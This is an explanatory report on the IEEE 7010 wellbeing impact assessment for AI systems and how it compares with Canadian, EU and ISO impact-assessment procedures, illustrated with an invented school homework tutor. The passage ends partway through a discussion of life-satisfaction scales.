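# Technical standards for assessing the wellbeing impact of autonomous and intelligent systems

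## What IEEE 7010 is and where it came from

IEEE 7010-2020 describes how an organisation can measure the effect of an AI system on human wellbeing. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body that also writes technical standards, published it on 1 May 2020. Its full title is *Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems on Human Well-Being*. "Autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS) is IEEE's term for what most people, and this report, call AI systems. Wellbeing means how well people's lives go, which covers both how they feel about their lives and conditions such as health, work and environment.

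The document centres on a procedure called the wellbeing impact assessment (WIA). An organisation that follows it asks people how a system affects them, chooses wellbeing indicators, measures them over time and uses the results to improve the system. An indicator is a measured quantity, such as a survey answer or a health statistic, that gives evidence about one part of wellbeing. This description follows Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues' paper *IEEE 7010* (2020), whose four authors all belonged to the working group that wrote the document.

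### What kind of document it is

A technical standard is a written agreement about how to make, test or do something. Many standards are voluntary, including IEEE's, which carry a notice that their use is "wholly voluntary" and that there may be other ways to do the same job. A voluntary standard has legal force only if something else gives it that force, such as a law that cites it or a buyer's contract that includes it. Schiff and colleagues also point to weaker effects. A company that follows an industry standard can show good faith beyond the legal minimum and may reduce its liability, and governments sometimes take such conduct into account when they award contracts or grants. These effects are possible for IEEE 7010, but Schiff and colleagues name no law or contract that requires it.

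IEEE also grades its documents by strength. According to the operations manual of IEEE SA, the institute's standards association, a *standard* in the strict sense contains mandatory requirements, which it generally expresses with the verb "shall". A *recommended practice* presents procedures that IEEE prefers, and normally uses "should". A *guide* suggests alternative approaches without clearly recommending any of them. (Schiff and colleagues also rank "trial-use" documents below recommended practices, but in the manual trial use is a limit of three years that can apply to a document of any of these types.)

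IEEE's style manual, in the chapter *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, uses "shall" for what a user must do to conform to a standard and "should" for a course that IEEE prefers but does not require. Conforming is voluntary, but a firm that skips a "shall" cannot truthfully claim to conform. The IEEE 7010 procedure is recommended, in the sense of "should", so a firm that leaves out part of it breaks no rule, and it is hard to say which omission would make the sentence "we follow IEEE 7010" false.

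### From a dinner debate to a published document

The project grew out of a dinner debate at the European Parliament in Brussels on 11 April 2017. The host was Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg who had steered the Parliament's report on civil law rules for robots. The forum Knowledge4Innovation (K4I) organised the debate with IEEE, whose Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of AI, supplied the experts. K4I and IEEE's background paper, *Prioritizing Wellbeing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), asked how society could flourish if AI makers prioritised measures of wellbeing, environmental sustainability and income equality instead of relying on gross domestic product (GDP) alone. It called for standards that would promote such measures, including details of how to train AI systems to recognise and prioritise them.

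Fabrice Murtin, an economist at the OECD, told the guests that GDP was not enough and that someone had to track how digital technology affects every dimension of wellbeing. John C. Havens, who directed the IEEE Global Initiative, thought that market forces would prevail over ethics until economists could demonstrate other forms of value. *Prioritizing Human Well-being in the Age of AI*, an outside report on the evening by DataEthics, described more shared good intentions than debate. Delvaux had more or less predicted this in her opening remarks, saying that everyone wants technology to serve human beings but that the details would be more complicated.

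Havens asked IEEE to authorise a project on 1 May 2017, less than three weeks later, and IEEE approved it on 15 June. The authorisation form, IEEE's *Wellbeing Metrics Standard for Ethical Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017), gives the document type as "Standard". It also argues against GDP with the example of a traffic jam, which raises GDP because the cars burn more petrol, though few people would argue that the drivers are happier for it. The standard was to set out metrics and a baseline for the kinds of data that AI systems "should analyze and include (in their programming and functioning)" to increase wellbeing.

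While that project ran, the Global Initiative was also preparing *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations on the ethics of AI. It had issued drafts in 2016 and 2017, and the First Edition of March 2019 has a chapter on wellbeing. *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers* (Musikanski, 2020) traces this chapter to the Brussels event, and IEEE 7010 to both. Laura Musikanski chaired the working group at the end, so she was well placed to know. But the dates suggest that the chapter and the standard were developed more in parallel, since IEEE had authorised the standard nearly two years before the First Edition came out, and the same people worked on both.

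IEEE 7010 changed from a standard to a recommended practice late in its drafting. The versions of 9 June and 23 October 2019 were both titled "Draft Standard for Well-being Metrics for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems", according to the document history attached to the October draft (IEEE, 2019). By 2 January 2020 the draft was called a "Recommended Practice" and had its final title. The change probably became official on 7 November 2019, the date IEEE (2020) now lists for the project's authorisation. The IEEE SA Standards Board approved the text on 5 March 2020. IEEE published it on 1 May and still lists it as active.

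In those ten weeks, the document went from "shall" to "should", and the subject of its title changed from metrics to the assessment of impact. Schiff and colleagues say the wording became weaker because people still had to learn how AI affects wellbeing and how organisations could take account of it. In the published version's scope statement (IEEE, 2020), metrics support an assessment process, and the stated purpose is to give insights to the people who create AI systems. Neither statement includes the 2017 plan to put wellbeing data into the programming of the systems, so the document is now mainly a procedure for people to carry out.

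### What the document means by wellbeing

IEEE 7010 defines wellbeing as the "continuous and sustainable physical, mental, and social flourishing of individuals, communities and populations", where people's "economic needs are cared for" "within a thriving ecological environment". This definition is broad even by the standards of the field. It covers groups as well as individuals, so a product that pleases each of its users can still do badly if it weakens their community. It also includes the natural environment, which many people would treat as a separate concern. The definition doesn't assign weights to the parts of wellbeing, so it doesn't settle how to judge a system that improves one part and damages another.

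Researchers distinguish several kinds of wellbeing, and four terms come up constantly:

- *Hedonic* wellbeing is a matter of how life feels, above all the balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotions.
- *Eudaimonic* wellbeing is flourishing in a wider sense, which includes things like purpose, personal growth and good relationships with other people.
- *Subjective* wellbeing is a person's own experience and judgement of their life, which researchers usually collect through surveys.
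- *Objective* wellbeing consists of conditions that an outsider can observe, such as income, life expectancy or graduation rates.

The first two terms concern what a good life consists of, and the other two concern whether the evidence comes from inside or outside the person. The pairs therefore overlap, and a single survey can ask about both pleasure and purpose. The boundaries are not quite settled. Schiff and colleagues put satisfaction with life under hedonic wellbeing, while the IEEE Global Initiative's *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)*, a companion to *Ethically Aligned Design*, treats it as a third category alongside emotion and flourishing.

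The same companion uses public safety to show why an assessor would want both subjective and objective evidence. Crime in a town can fall while its residents feel less safe. Police figures alone would then show an improvement and a survey of residents alone would show a decline, even if both were accurate.

IEEE 7010 groups its indicators under twelve areas of life, which it calls domains:

- affect (that is, feelings)
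- community
- culture
- economy
- education
- environment
- government
- health
- human settlements
- psychological or mental wellbeing
- satisfaction with life
- work

Some domains cover more than their names suggest. For instance, government includes human rights indicators, and environment includes pollution, waste and ecological diversity. Schiff and colleagues count twelve domains in their main text but name only eleven. The missing one, satisfaction with life, appears only in their recommendations. The October 2020 conference version has the same discrepancy and omits the recommendation that contained the full list.

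### The assessment in outline

The WIA has five activities. First, the organisation analyses what its system is for, who will use it and what good or harm it might do, then puts similar questions to users and other stakeholders (anyone the system affects or might affect). Second, it draws up an indicators dashboard, which lists the indicators chosen for the system, with the source, domain and reason for each and any adaptation. Third, it plans and carries out data collection, starting with a baseline measured before people encounter the system and including similar people who do not have it. Fourth, it analyses the data and improves the system. Fifth, it repeats the process with better questions, indicators and data for as long as the system is in use.

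### The case for judging AI by wellbeing

Suppose a school authority runs 20 schools with 200 pupils each. It buys an AI homework tutor and gives it to 10 of the schools in the first term and to the other 10 later. The company that makes the tutor can count licences and revenue. The authority can track the cost per pupil and perhaps how much homework is handed in. All of these figures could be excellent without anyone knowing whether the 2,000 pupils in the first 10 schools were sleeping less, or arguing less with their parents about homework.

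IEEE 7010 is meant to address roughly this gap. Schiff and colleagues argue that companies which put short-term financial gain first too often fail to protect the public, and they cite persistent inequality and ecological damage as reasons for concern. Musikanski argues more bluntly that a manufacturer's wish to avoid harm is immaterial if it optimises the product to sell in an economy that pursues growth and ignores wellbeing. Schiff and colleagues also criticise purely technical fixes. They argue that engineers can adopt a design process they presume to be ethical without checking what the finished system does to people, and that a focus on engineering leaves too much of the responsibility with engineers and too little with the company.

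The argument against revenue is sound, though limited. A sale is some evidence that the buyer wanted the product, but in the example the authority buys the tutor and children use it. The argument against GDP fits less well. When announcing the document, IEEE (2020) presented its indicators as going beyond "common key performance indicators such as GDP", but GDP describes a whole economy, and no firm judges a homework tutor by it. Statisticians built many of the best-known alternatives to describe countries too. GDP's failings don't show that a survey question which works for a nation will detect the effect of one product on a few thousand pupils. Schiff and colleagues recognise this difficulty and say that IEEE 7010 lets organisations adapt indicators for smaller groups.

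They claim five benefits for an organisation that adopts a wellbeing perspective. Its staff become aware that wellbeing is relevant to their work. It gets evidence about effects instead of relying on assumptions. It builds the infrastructure to handle that evidence, such as data collection, assigned roles and a place in decision-making. It better manages risks to the public and to its own reputation and legal position. And it can improve people's wellbeing by using what it has learned to change the system.

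This was still a forecast when the paper appeared, and the paper acknowledges that there were no examples or case studies of the document in use. It was not written by neutral observers, since Havens had started the project and Musikanski had chaired the working group, though a footnote says that it gives the authors' own opinions and not an official IEEE position. The later conference version is more careful in places. The earlier text states that a wellbeing perspective "provides five benefits", while the conference version only suggests this and changes "provides key guidance" to "aims to provide guidance".

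The first four benefits are changes inside the organisation, and a diligent firm could probably achieve them all without making anyone's life better. The fifth is the reason for having the document. It depends on whether the procedure measures what it is meant to measure and whether anyone acts on the result, neither of which can be determined from the definition or the list of domains.

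## Choosing an assessment procedure

IEEE 7010 is one of several procedures that an organisation could use to assess how its AI system affects people. The procedures differ most in when the organisation collects evidence. In a forecast, staff fill in a questionnaire before launch, recording what the system might do. In a measurement, they collect data from people before and after launch to see what changed. Canada and the European Union each make one forecasting procedure compulsory for some organisations. The procedures that measure wellbeing, including IEEE 7010, are all voluntary.

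A large advantage of a forecast is that it comes while the design is still easy to change. The participants in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) wanted to use their template to guide the design of AI uses, not only to show compliance before launch. But a forecast is limited by what the people making it know or can guess, which may not be much for something like pupils' sleep.

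### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires Canadian federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before they start using an automated decision system. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that departments use in making administrative decisions and that they developed or procured after 1 April 2020. Companies and local school authorities do not have to complete an AIA.

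As the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described it on 28 May 2026, the assessment is a scored questionnaire in which departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, place the system at one of four levels. A system that scores 25% or less is at Level I and has hardly any impact, while one that scores above 75% is at Level IV, the most serious. Between them are Level II (moderate) and Level III (high), with the boundary at 50%.

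The level determines some of the safeguards the department must adopt, such as the type of peer review and how far humans must take part in decisions. One assessment published by the Government of Canada listed the required measures for training, business continuity and approval to operate as "None".

Health and wellbeing is one topic within the impact questions, alongside rights, equality, dignity, privacy, economic interests and the natural environment. The 20 impact questions are worth 52 points in total, slightly fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system that received the maximum score on every impact question and zero on everything else would score 31% and be rated Level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows that a serious effect on wellbeing can add only a little to the total by itself.

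The mitigation score lowers a system's risk score by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and otherwise has no effect. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the risk score drops to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II. With 61, it stays at Level III. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the mitigation points, so a department can qualify for the reduction without earning any points for consultation.

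Another rule is that departments should select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it is incautious for risk questions, because it treats ignorance as low risk. This is a problem for assessing wellbeing, where departments normally start without knowing the answers.

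Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, and must then review it on a schedule. The directive separately requires them to test systems and monitor outcomes, but the official guidance on the tool does not call for surveying people's wellbeing before and after deployment.

Canada's publication requirements are stricter than those of any voluntary procedure. Departments must publish the final assessment results on the government's open data portal in English and French. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) changed the duty from "completing and releasing" the results to "completing, approving and publishing" them.

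The record of assessments is less complete than the rule would suggest. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reports that the Globe and Mail found only one submission in the tool's early days, from the Treasury Board itself. A 2024 article in The Conversation counted 18. Nearly half of the published assessments concerned systems at the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

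In November 2025 the government opened a federal AI Register. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that it lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. The rate of compliance with the directive remains unclear, because many of the systems without a published assessment probably fall outside it. The Register includes projects at an early stage, and 86% of its systems serve internal efficiency. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, noted that the assessments are meant to be on the portal "(and some are)", and proposed that the Register link to them. The links would show which systems had an assessment, but not which ones needed it.

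The quality of the assessments has also varied. IT departments often ran the earlier ones, and one person quoted by the World Privacy Forum doubted that technical experts with no background in law or social impacts were equipped for the job. The Forum also warns that users can misread such scores, especially when a tool has little documentation. Canada documents its scoring in full, so an outsider can check the arithmetic above.

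### The EU's rights assessment and its checklist

Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI by level of risk, requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The requirement applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

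The assessor describes how the organisation will use the system, including how often and for how long. The assessor also describes who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if the harms occur. The organisation then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results. If the organisation is a public authority, it must also enter a summary in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.

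The Article 27 duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 27 should apply from the earlier date, because the later one is for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law.

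Article 27 protects rights, so it covers wellbeing only where a right is at stake. This excludes many harms to adults, since a system can make people lonelier or more bored without infringing any right. Children have broader protection because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles them to the protection and care necessary for their wellbeing, so an assessor could reasonably treat their lost sleep as relevant. Article 27 requires the organisation to describe likely harms and update the description if the facts change, but not to measure whether the harms happened.

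The EU also has an older, voluntary checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). An expert group appointed by the European Commission published it in July 2020, less than three months after IEEE 7010. One of its seven headings is "societal and environmental well-being", and the questions under it concern the environment, jobs and skills, and society and democracy at large. An assessor concerned about individual users will find more under the heading on human agency, which has questions about over-reliance, attachment and addictive behaviour.

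Many ALTAI questions have the form "Did you take measures to...?", so the answers record what the developer did. A firm could truthfully answer yes to the question on addiction even if its product still keeps children up at night. Anyone may use the list without publishing their answers.

### International standards for AI and for communities

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, usually known as ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025. It gives guidance to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems on assessing how those systems affect individuals and societies. Much of it covers how to run the process: when to assess, who is responsible, what thresholds mark a use as sensitive, who approves the result and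 how to monitor it afterwards. The rest covers what to document, including unintended uses, affected parties, benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse. An annex supplies a template.

Its section on effects is titled "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts", so an assessor can include measured results as well as predictions. But the document is only guidance, so no one is obliged to measure or publish anything. Wellbeing is also not prominent in it. BSI (2025), the British standards body, lists the factors in its taxonomy of harms and benefits as responsibility, transparency, fairness, consistency, reliability, safety, security and privacy. These are mostly qualities of a well-run system. An organisation could add sleep or loneliness, but only if it thought to do so.

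ISO/IEC 42005 has more force when used with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. One requirement is to assess the potential consequences of AI systems for individuals, groups and societies, and to document the result. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to do that, and has an annex on using the two standards together. A buyer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can therefore infer that the supplier has a process for assessing impact, but not that anyone's wellbeing improved or that the supplier checked whether it did.

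ISO 25554, *Ageing societies — Guidelines for promoting wellbeing in communities* (2024), was not written for AI, but its method is closer to that of IEEE 7010. It is for towns, firms and other communities that want to promote healthy ageing. A community chooses its own concept of wellbeing, sets expected outcomes for the short, medium and long term, and builds an index from measurable indicators. It then provides services, compares the index with the expected outcomes and adjusts both the services and the index. Individuals always choose whether to report their own data, and the community shares some or all of the indices with its members.

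ISO 25554 involves measured outcomes, but it compares them with a target, whereas IEEE 7010 also includes a comparison with similar people who do not have the system. A town can meet its target because the economy improved or the winter was mild, and the index alone can't distinguish this from the effect of a service. ISO 25554 also excludes economic and financial matters and the management of occupational safety, which IEEE 7010 would place under its economy and work domains. A council that already runs an ISO 25554 programme would have useful indicators when an AI system is introduced, but it would need another method to isolate the system's effect.

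### The Good Work assessment

The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research institute, developed a procedure specifically for work. Its case study for the UK government, *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, describes a voluntary process for employers and engineers, supported by a grants programme of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The process uses a charter that sets out ten dimensions of good work, so it covers job quality in much more detail than a general questionnaire would.

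An employer first documents how it or its supplier designed the system and how it plans to introduce it. This information helps the employer decide whether a full assessment is proportionate. If so, the employer brings in workers and their representatives, forecasts the risks, plans mitigation and sets up monitoring for the life of the system. IFOW also recommends a standing workplace forum where managers and workers can review the system and contest its effects. The forum is a strength because workers often notice changes in their jobs long before those changes appear in any statistics, and it gives them a place to report what they notice.

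The process therefore combines a forecast with later monitoring, but IFOW does not describe a baseline or a comparison group. It wants workers to be able to scrutinise the technical audits and calls for transparent documentation, but does not mention a duty to publish. It also acknowledges that it does not specify how to choose a good technical auditor. On pilots, IFOW says it is supporting the use and revision of the process through "the Sandbox", and expects to learn more from practical use about what counts as a meaningful explanation. The case study reports no results from this work, so it provides no evidence that the process leads to better jobs.

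### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who must or may use it | Coverage of wellbeing | Forecast or measured outcomes | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7010 | Anyone; voluntary | Twelve domains, from feelings to environment | Both; baseline, repeated measurement and comparison group | Optional |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Anyone; guidance, useful for meeting ISO/IEC 42001 | General benefits and harms to individuals and societies | Mainly a forecast, with room for actual impacts and monitoring | No duty |
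| Canada's AIA | Federal departments must; others may | One topic among the impact questions | Forecast; separate duty to monitor outcomes | Compulsory, on the open data portal |
| ALTAI | Anyone; voluntary | Environment, work and society; some questions on attachment and addiction | Self-check of measures taken | No duty |
| Article 27, EU AI Act | Public bodies, providers of public services, some credit and insurance uses; from 2 December 2027 | Indirect, through fundamental rights | Forecast, with updates | Notice to authority; public bodies also enter a summary in an EU database |
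| Good Work assessment | Employers; voluntary | Ten dimensions of good work | Forecast, then monitoring | Documentation open to workers; no stated duty to publish |
| ISO 25554 | Any community; voluntary; not written for AI | The community's own concept of wellbeing | Measured indices against expected outcomes | Some or all indices, to members |

### The homework tutor under two procedures

The invented school authority could borrow Canada's questionnaire before giving the tutor to the first 10 schools. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page, an open licence allows use outside the federal government, and an earlier version with around 80 questions took at least 35 minutes. The current version has 106 questions and might take a morning if the staff have the supplier's documents ready.

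The form fits awkwardly at first because its designers had administrative decisions in mind, not help with homework. Filling it in could still prompt a useful discussion before 2,000 pupils start using the tutor. If teachers use the tutor's scores to sort pupils into ability groups, the tutor contributes to decisions about children that parents may want to challenge. The staff might also discover that the supplier can't explain how the tutor selects exercises, that it keeps children's answers for years, or that nobody has consulted the parents.

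The staff have to guess when answering the questions about health and wellbeing. Someone on the team who has teenagers may suspect that the tutor will keep them up late, or the possibility may not occur to anyone. If someone raises it but nobody knows the answer, the official instruction is to choose the lowest score, so a possible effect on sleep is not counted in the total.

Now suppose the authority follows IEEE 7010 instead. Its staff interview pupils, parents and teachers, hear about bedtimes and arguments over homework, and add both to the indicators dashboard. They survey pupils in all 20 schools before and after the first term, during which only 10 of the schools have the tutor. If pupils in those 10 schools sleep less than before, while sleep in the other 10 has barely changed, the authority has evidence about the tutor itself. It could not have got this evidence from a staff questionnaire,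 and it can still change the tutor before the other 2,000 pupils get it.

It also arrives after the first 2,000 children have slept badly for a term. The survey averages may also hide rare but serious harm, such as the tutor giving one distressed child a dangerous answer. And the authority could complete the assessment without properly checking appeals or data security. Schiff and colleagues state that IEEE 7010 is not a standard for data protection or algorithmic bias. They also acknowledge a tension between collecting wellbeing data and protecting privacy, which applies here because the authority would have to protect its records of how 4,000 children sleep and quarrel.

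### When IEEE 7010 is worth the trouble

IEEE 7010 is most useful when an effect is gradual, spread over many people and hard to predict from the design, as with effects on sleep, loneliness, confidence and family relationships. The organisation also needs to be able to take measurements before launch and find a comparison group of similar people without the system. A staggered introduction, like the one in the 20 schools, provides both at little extra cost. Without these measurements and a comparison group, IEEE 7010 loses much of its advantage over a good forecast, and costs more.

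A narrower procedure is better when the concern is specific. An employer who suspects that a hiring tool favours men should run a bias audit, which New York City's law on such tools requires in any case, rather than wait for a survey of life satisfaction. An employer who is changing how 30 warehouse staff get their shifts would probably learn more from IFOW's forum than from the average of 30 questionnaires. If one failure could injure someone, the organisation has to find the hazard before launch.

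Legal duties also take priority in choosing a procedure. Schiff and colleagues suggest that companies could use IEEE 7010 to show readiness for future laws. The standard might help a public body gather material for an Article 27 assessment, since both involve identifying the people affected and the harms they might suffer. It would not replace that assessment, because Article 27 prescribes its own contents and IEEE 7010 treats human rights as a set of indicators within its government domain.

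Many organisations would do best to combine the two approaches, but the order matters. Schiff and colleagues propose that practitioners could apply the wellbeing assessment first and use its findings to choose tools for fairness and transparency. For a system that nobody has used yet, the reverse order seems more sensible, because a forecast takes days and can rule out the worst designs. The forecast also lists suspected effects on wellbeing, so the organisation can spend its survey budget on investigating those.

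## Deciding who is affected and choosing the indicators

An organisation that follows IEEE 7010 first works out whom its system might affect and how, then uses the answers to draw up a list of indicators. These two activities involve almost no measurement. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair, because a survey can't detect effects on people who never received it or on parts of life it didn't cover.

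### Five questions for the organisation

The first activity starts with an internal analysis. Schiff and colleagues list five questions that the organisation should answer:

1. What is the AI system?
2. What need does it meet, or what problem does it solve?
3. Who will use it, including people the designers didn't have in mind?
4. Who else might it affect?
5. What good and harm is it likely to do, and how could the organisation reduce the harm?

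The invented school authority's tutor is a program for pupils aged 11 to 14 that sets maths exercises, gives hints when a pupil is stuck, marks the answers and sends the teacher a weekly report. Officially, it is needed for pupils who have nobody at home to help them with maths, though the good price the supplier offered just before the end of the financial year may also have influenced the purchase. The official need is still worth recording, because the authority can then check whether those pupils benefit more than the rest, as they should.

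Pupils and their teachers are the obvious users of the tutor. Other users might include an older brother who does his sister's exercises, or a pupil who can't sleep and wants to talk about something other than maths. The tutor could also affect many people who never use it, such as parents, siblings who share the family computer, and friends who used to help each other with homework. An ordinary product test would include few of these people, because the supplier would be checking things like whether pupils can find the hint button and would have no reason to invite their parents.

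The answer to the fifth question is a forecast, and its quality depends on who helps make it. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) cite workplace research which found that engineers often concentrate on a single product and the physical harm it might cause, and less on social, emotional or economic harm. They also worry that technical staff and the people who think about wider consequences can work in separate parts of a company with little contact. If the authority leaves the question to its IT department, it will probably get a list of crashes and data leaks. It should also consult a couple of teachers and whoever handles parents' phone complaints.

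Schiff, Rakova and colleagues point out that many harms come from several AI systems acting together over time. Suppose the pupils already spend 20 minutes an evening on a reading app and 20 on a language app, and the new tutor adds another 20. An assessor who looks only at the tutor would judge its 20 minutes harmless and miss that the three together take an hour. This is easiest to notice in the internal analysis, because the authority knows what else it has bought and the tutor's supplier may not.

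### Asking the people affected

The organisation then talks to users and other stakeholders, for instance through interviews and focus groups. It asks how they use the system or plan to use it, and what benefits and harms they have experienced or expect. For a school product, Schiff and colleagues would expect the organisation to involve pupils, teachers, parents and administrators. Their other example is an AI system for criminal justice, for which the conference version lists government employees, subject experts and "a variety of individuals associated with the criminal justice system". That description covers judges and prison officers as well as defendants and prisoners, so a company could consult quite widely without hearing from anyone its system might help send to prison.

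A pupil might tell an interviewer that maths homework makes her cry, but she probably won't say so in front of seven classmates. Focus groups are better for shared habits that people hardly notice until someone else mentions them. The authority could use both, with parents' consent, and should keep the pupils' own teachers out of the room. Few participants will have seen the tutor, so it would help to show it to them. Suppose the pupils say they would probably keep going until the tutor ran out of exercises, but its supply is endless. One girl says that she phones a friend when she is stuck and wouldn't need to any more. Parents expect fewer arguments about homework, or possibly arguments about different things. Teachers wonder who will read the weekly reports.

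The twelve domains are useful as a memory aid. Schiff and colleagues want organisations to look through the indicators in IEEE 7010 while they consider possible impacts, and to ask people about things like their health, work, community and social support. These questions may lead people to particular answers, since a parent who is asked about stress will probably find some to report. It seems better to start with open questions and then use the domains to cover whatever the conversation missed.

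Critics have long objected that this kind of consultation is token. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked eight ways of involving citizens in public decisions by how much power they gave citizens. She placed consultation fourth from the bottom and classed it as a form of tokenism, because people could speak but had no assurance that anyone would take notice. Sloane, Moss and colleagues made a related complaint about AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warning against "participation-washing".

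The objection has some force against IEEE 7010 as Schiff and colleagues describe it. The organisation chooses whom to invite, writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Schiff and colleagues say only that organisations "can" report the results to stakeholders. A firm could run excellent focus groups, change nothing in response, and still cite them in its annual report.

It doesn't follow that a firm should do whatever the groups want. Eight parents who happen to be free on a Tuesday evening don't represent the families of 4,000 pupils, and some of them will want incompatible things. But the authority could give them a limited amount of real influence:

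- It could hold the meetings while the supplier can still change the tutor.
- It could seek out the families who never reply to letters, and pay people for their time.
- It could let pupils, parents and teachers each choose one indicator that staff may not remove.
- It could publish every concern that people raised, with what it did about each.

Publishing the concerns costs very little and is probably the most useful of these, because anyone can then see which ones went nowhere.

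### Turning concerns into a dashboard

In the second activity, the organisation turns what it has heard into indicators. In an example from Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, a developer decides that the environment is an important area of concern and identifies more air pollution as a possible impact. It then uses a validated indicator to see whether air pollution has gone up or down. *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (2020) describes a related method for AI with a similar order: stakeholders, impacts, metrics for those impacts, and finally a dashboard of the metrics. The order matters because an organisation tempted to start from the data it already holds will tend to conclude that it affects people mainly in the ways those data record.

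Air pollution is an easy case, though, because people roughly agree on what it is and instruments can measure it. No instrument can detect the "different" arguments that the parents expect. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024), a paper by design researchers, describes two difficulties. The first is identifying which dimensions of wellbeing are relevant. Researchers have many theories of wellbeing, and the appropriate one may depend on the context, so what matters for Netflix viewers may not be what matters for pupils doing maths. The second is operationalising those dimensions, or turning them into something measurable.

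Van der Maden and colleagues also say that researchers lack methods for connecting small qualitative studies of wellbeing to large-scale metrics. An assessor turning focus group findings into dashboard metrics faces roughly this problem and shouldn't expect to find a formula for it. Their view that measurement must be continuous is more debatable. Continuous measurement suits a streaming service that adjusts its recommendations every day, but a school authority that will make one decision at the end of term can manage with a few good surveys.

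For each indicator on the dashboard, the organisation records its source, the reason for choosing it, its domain and any adaptation. The source lets readers look up the original wording and find out how other groups have answered. The reason connects the indicator to a concern that somebody raised. The list of domains shows which areas of life the dashboard leaves out. Readers also need to know about any adaptation, because earlier evidence about the indicator may no longer apply.

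Schiff and colleagues don't mention keeping a record of the indicators that an organisation considered and rejected, which seems like a gap. Without such a record, a concern raised in a focus group can be left off the dashboard, and the people who raised it won't know whether staff considered it or forgot it.

Schiff and colleagues illustrate the finished product with a hypothetical dashboard for autonomous vehicles, but they don't explain how they picked its indicators. In their introduction, they also promise hypothetical case studies of autonomous vehicles and healthcare robots, which don't appear in the body of the paper.

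An autonomous vehicle affects many people outside it. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues mention possible effects on traffic deaths, energy and the environment, physical infrastructure, urban design, productivity and unemployment. On an IEEE 7010 dashboard, traffic deaths would presumably come under health, energy under environment, urban design under human settlements, and lost jobs under work or economy. A survey of passengers would cover very little of this, and would miss pedestrians and taxi drivers who had lost their jobs, among others.

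IEEE 7010 includes sample indicators for each domain and refers to other sources. IEEE's *The State of Well-being Metrics* sorts the available measures into four groups: positive psychology, international governmental metrics, business metrics and crowdsourced data. *A New Paradigm for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Development* (Schiff, Murahwi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by people who led the IEEE project, points to the OECD's Better Life Index and the World Values Survey. It advises assessors to follow a principle of "rigorous but flexible indicators", using scientifically valid indicators but interpreting them in light of the product and its users.

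### Four ready-made scales

Most dashboards need at least one question about how people feel, and psychologists have already written many. The OECD published its *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* in 2013 and updated them in 2025. According to *Examining the American mindset on community well-being*, the guidelines distinguish three components: affect, eudaimonia and *life evaluation*, a considered judgement of one's life or of part of it, such as work.

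In the OECD's main question, on life evaluation, people rate how satisfied they are with life as a whole these days, from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). The 2013 edition's core set has four more questions, also answered from 0 to 10, about how worthwhile people find the things they do in life and how happy, worried and depressed they felt the day before. The 2025 update keeps life satisfaction as the main measure.

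A single question is quick to answer and easy to compare. According to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics*, the answers seem to match how people make major life decisions, and the question works similarly across countries and cultures. But one question gives only a partial picture of a person's life, so the larger surveys also include questions on topics such as income, health, education and recent emotions.

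The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, also measures life evaluation but uses five statements. People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the assessor adds up the ratings for a total between 5 and 35. One statement is that the person's life is close to their ideal. Another, which is poorly suited to respondents as young as 12, is that they would change almost nothing if they could live their life again.

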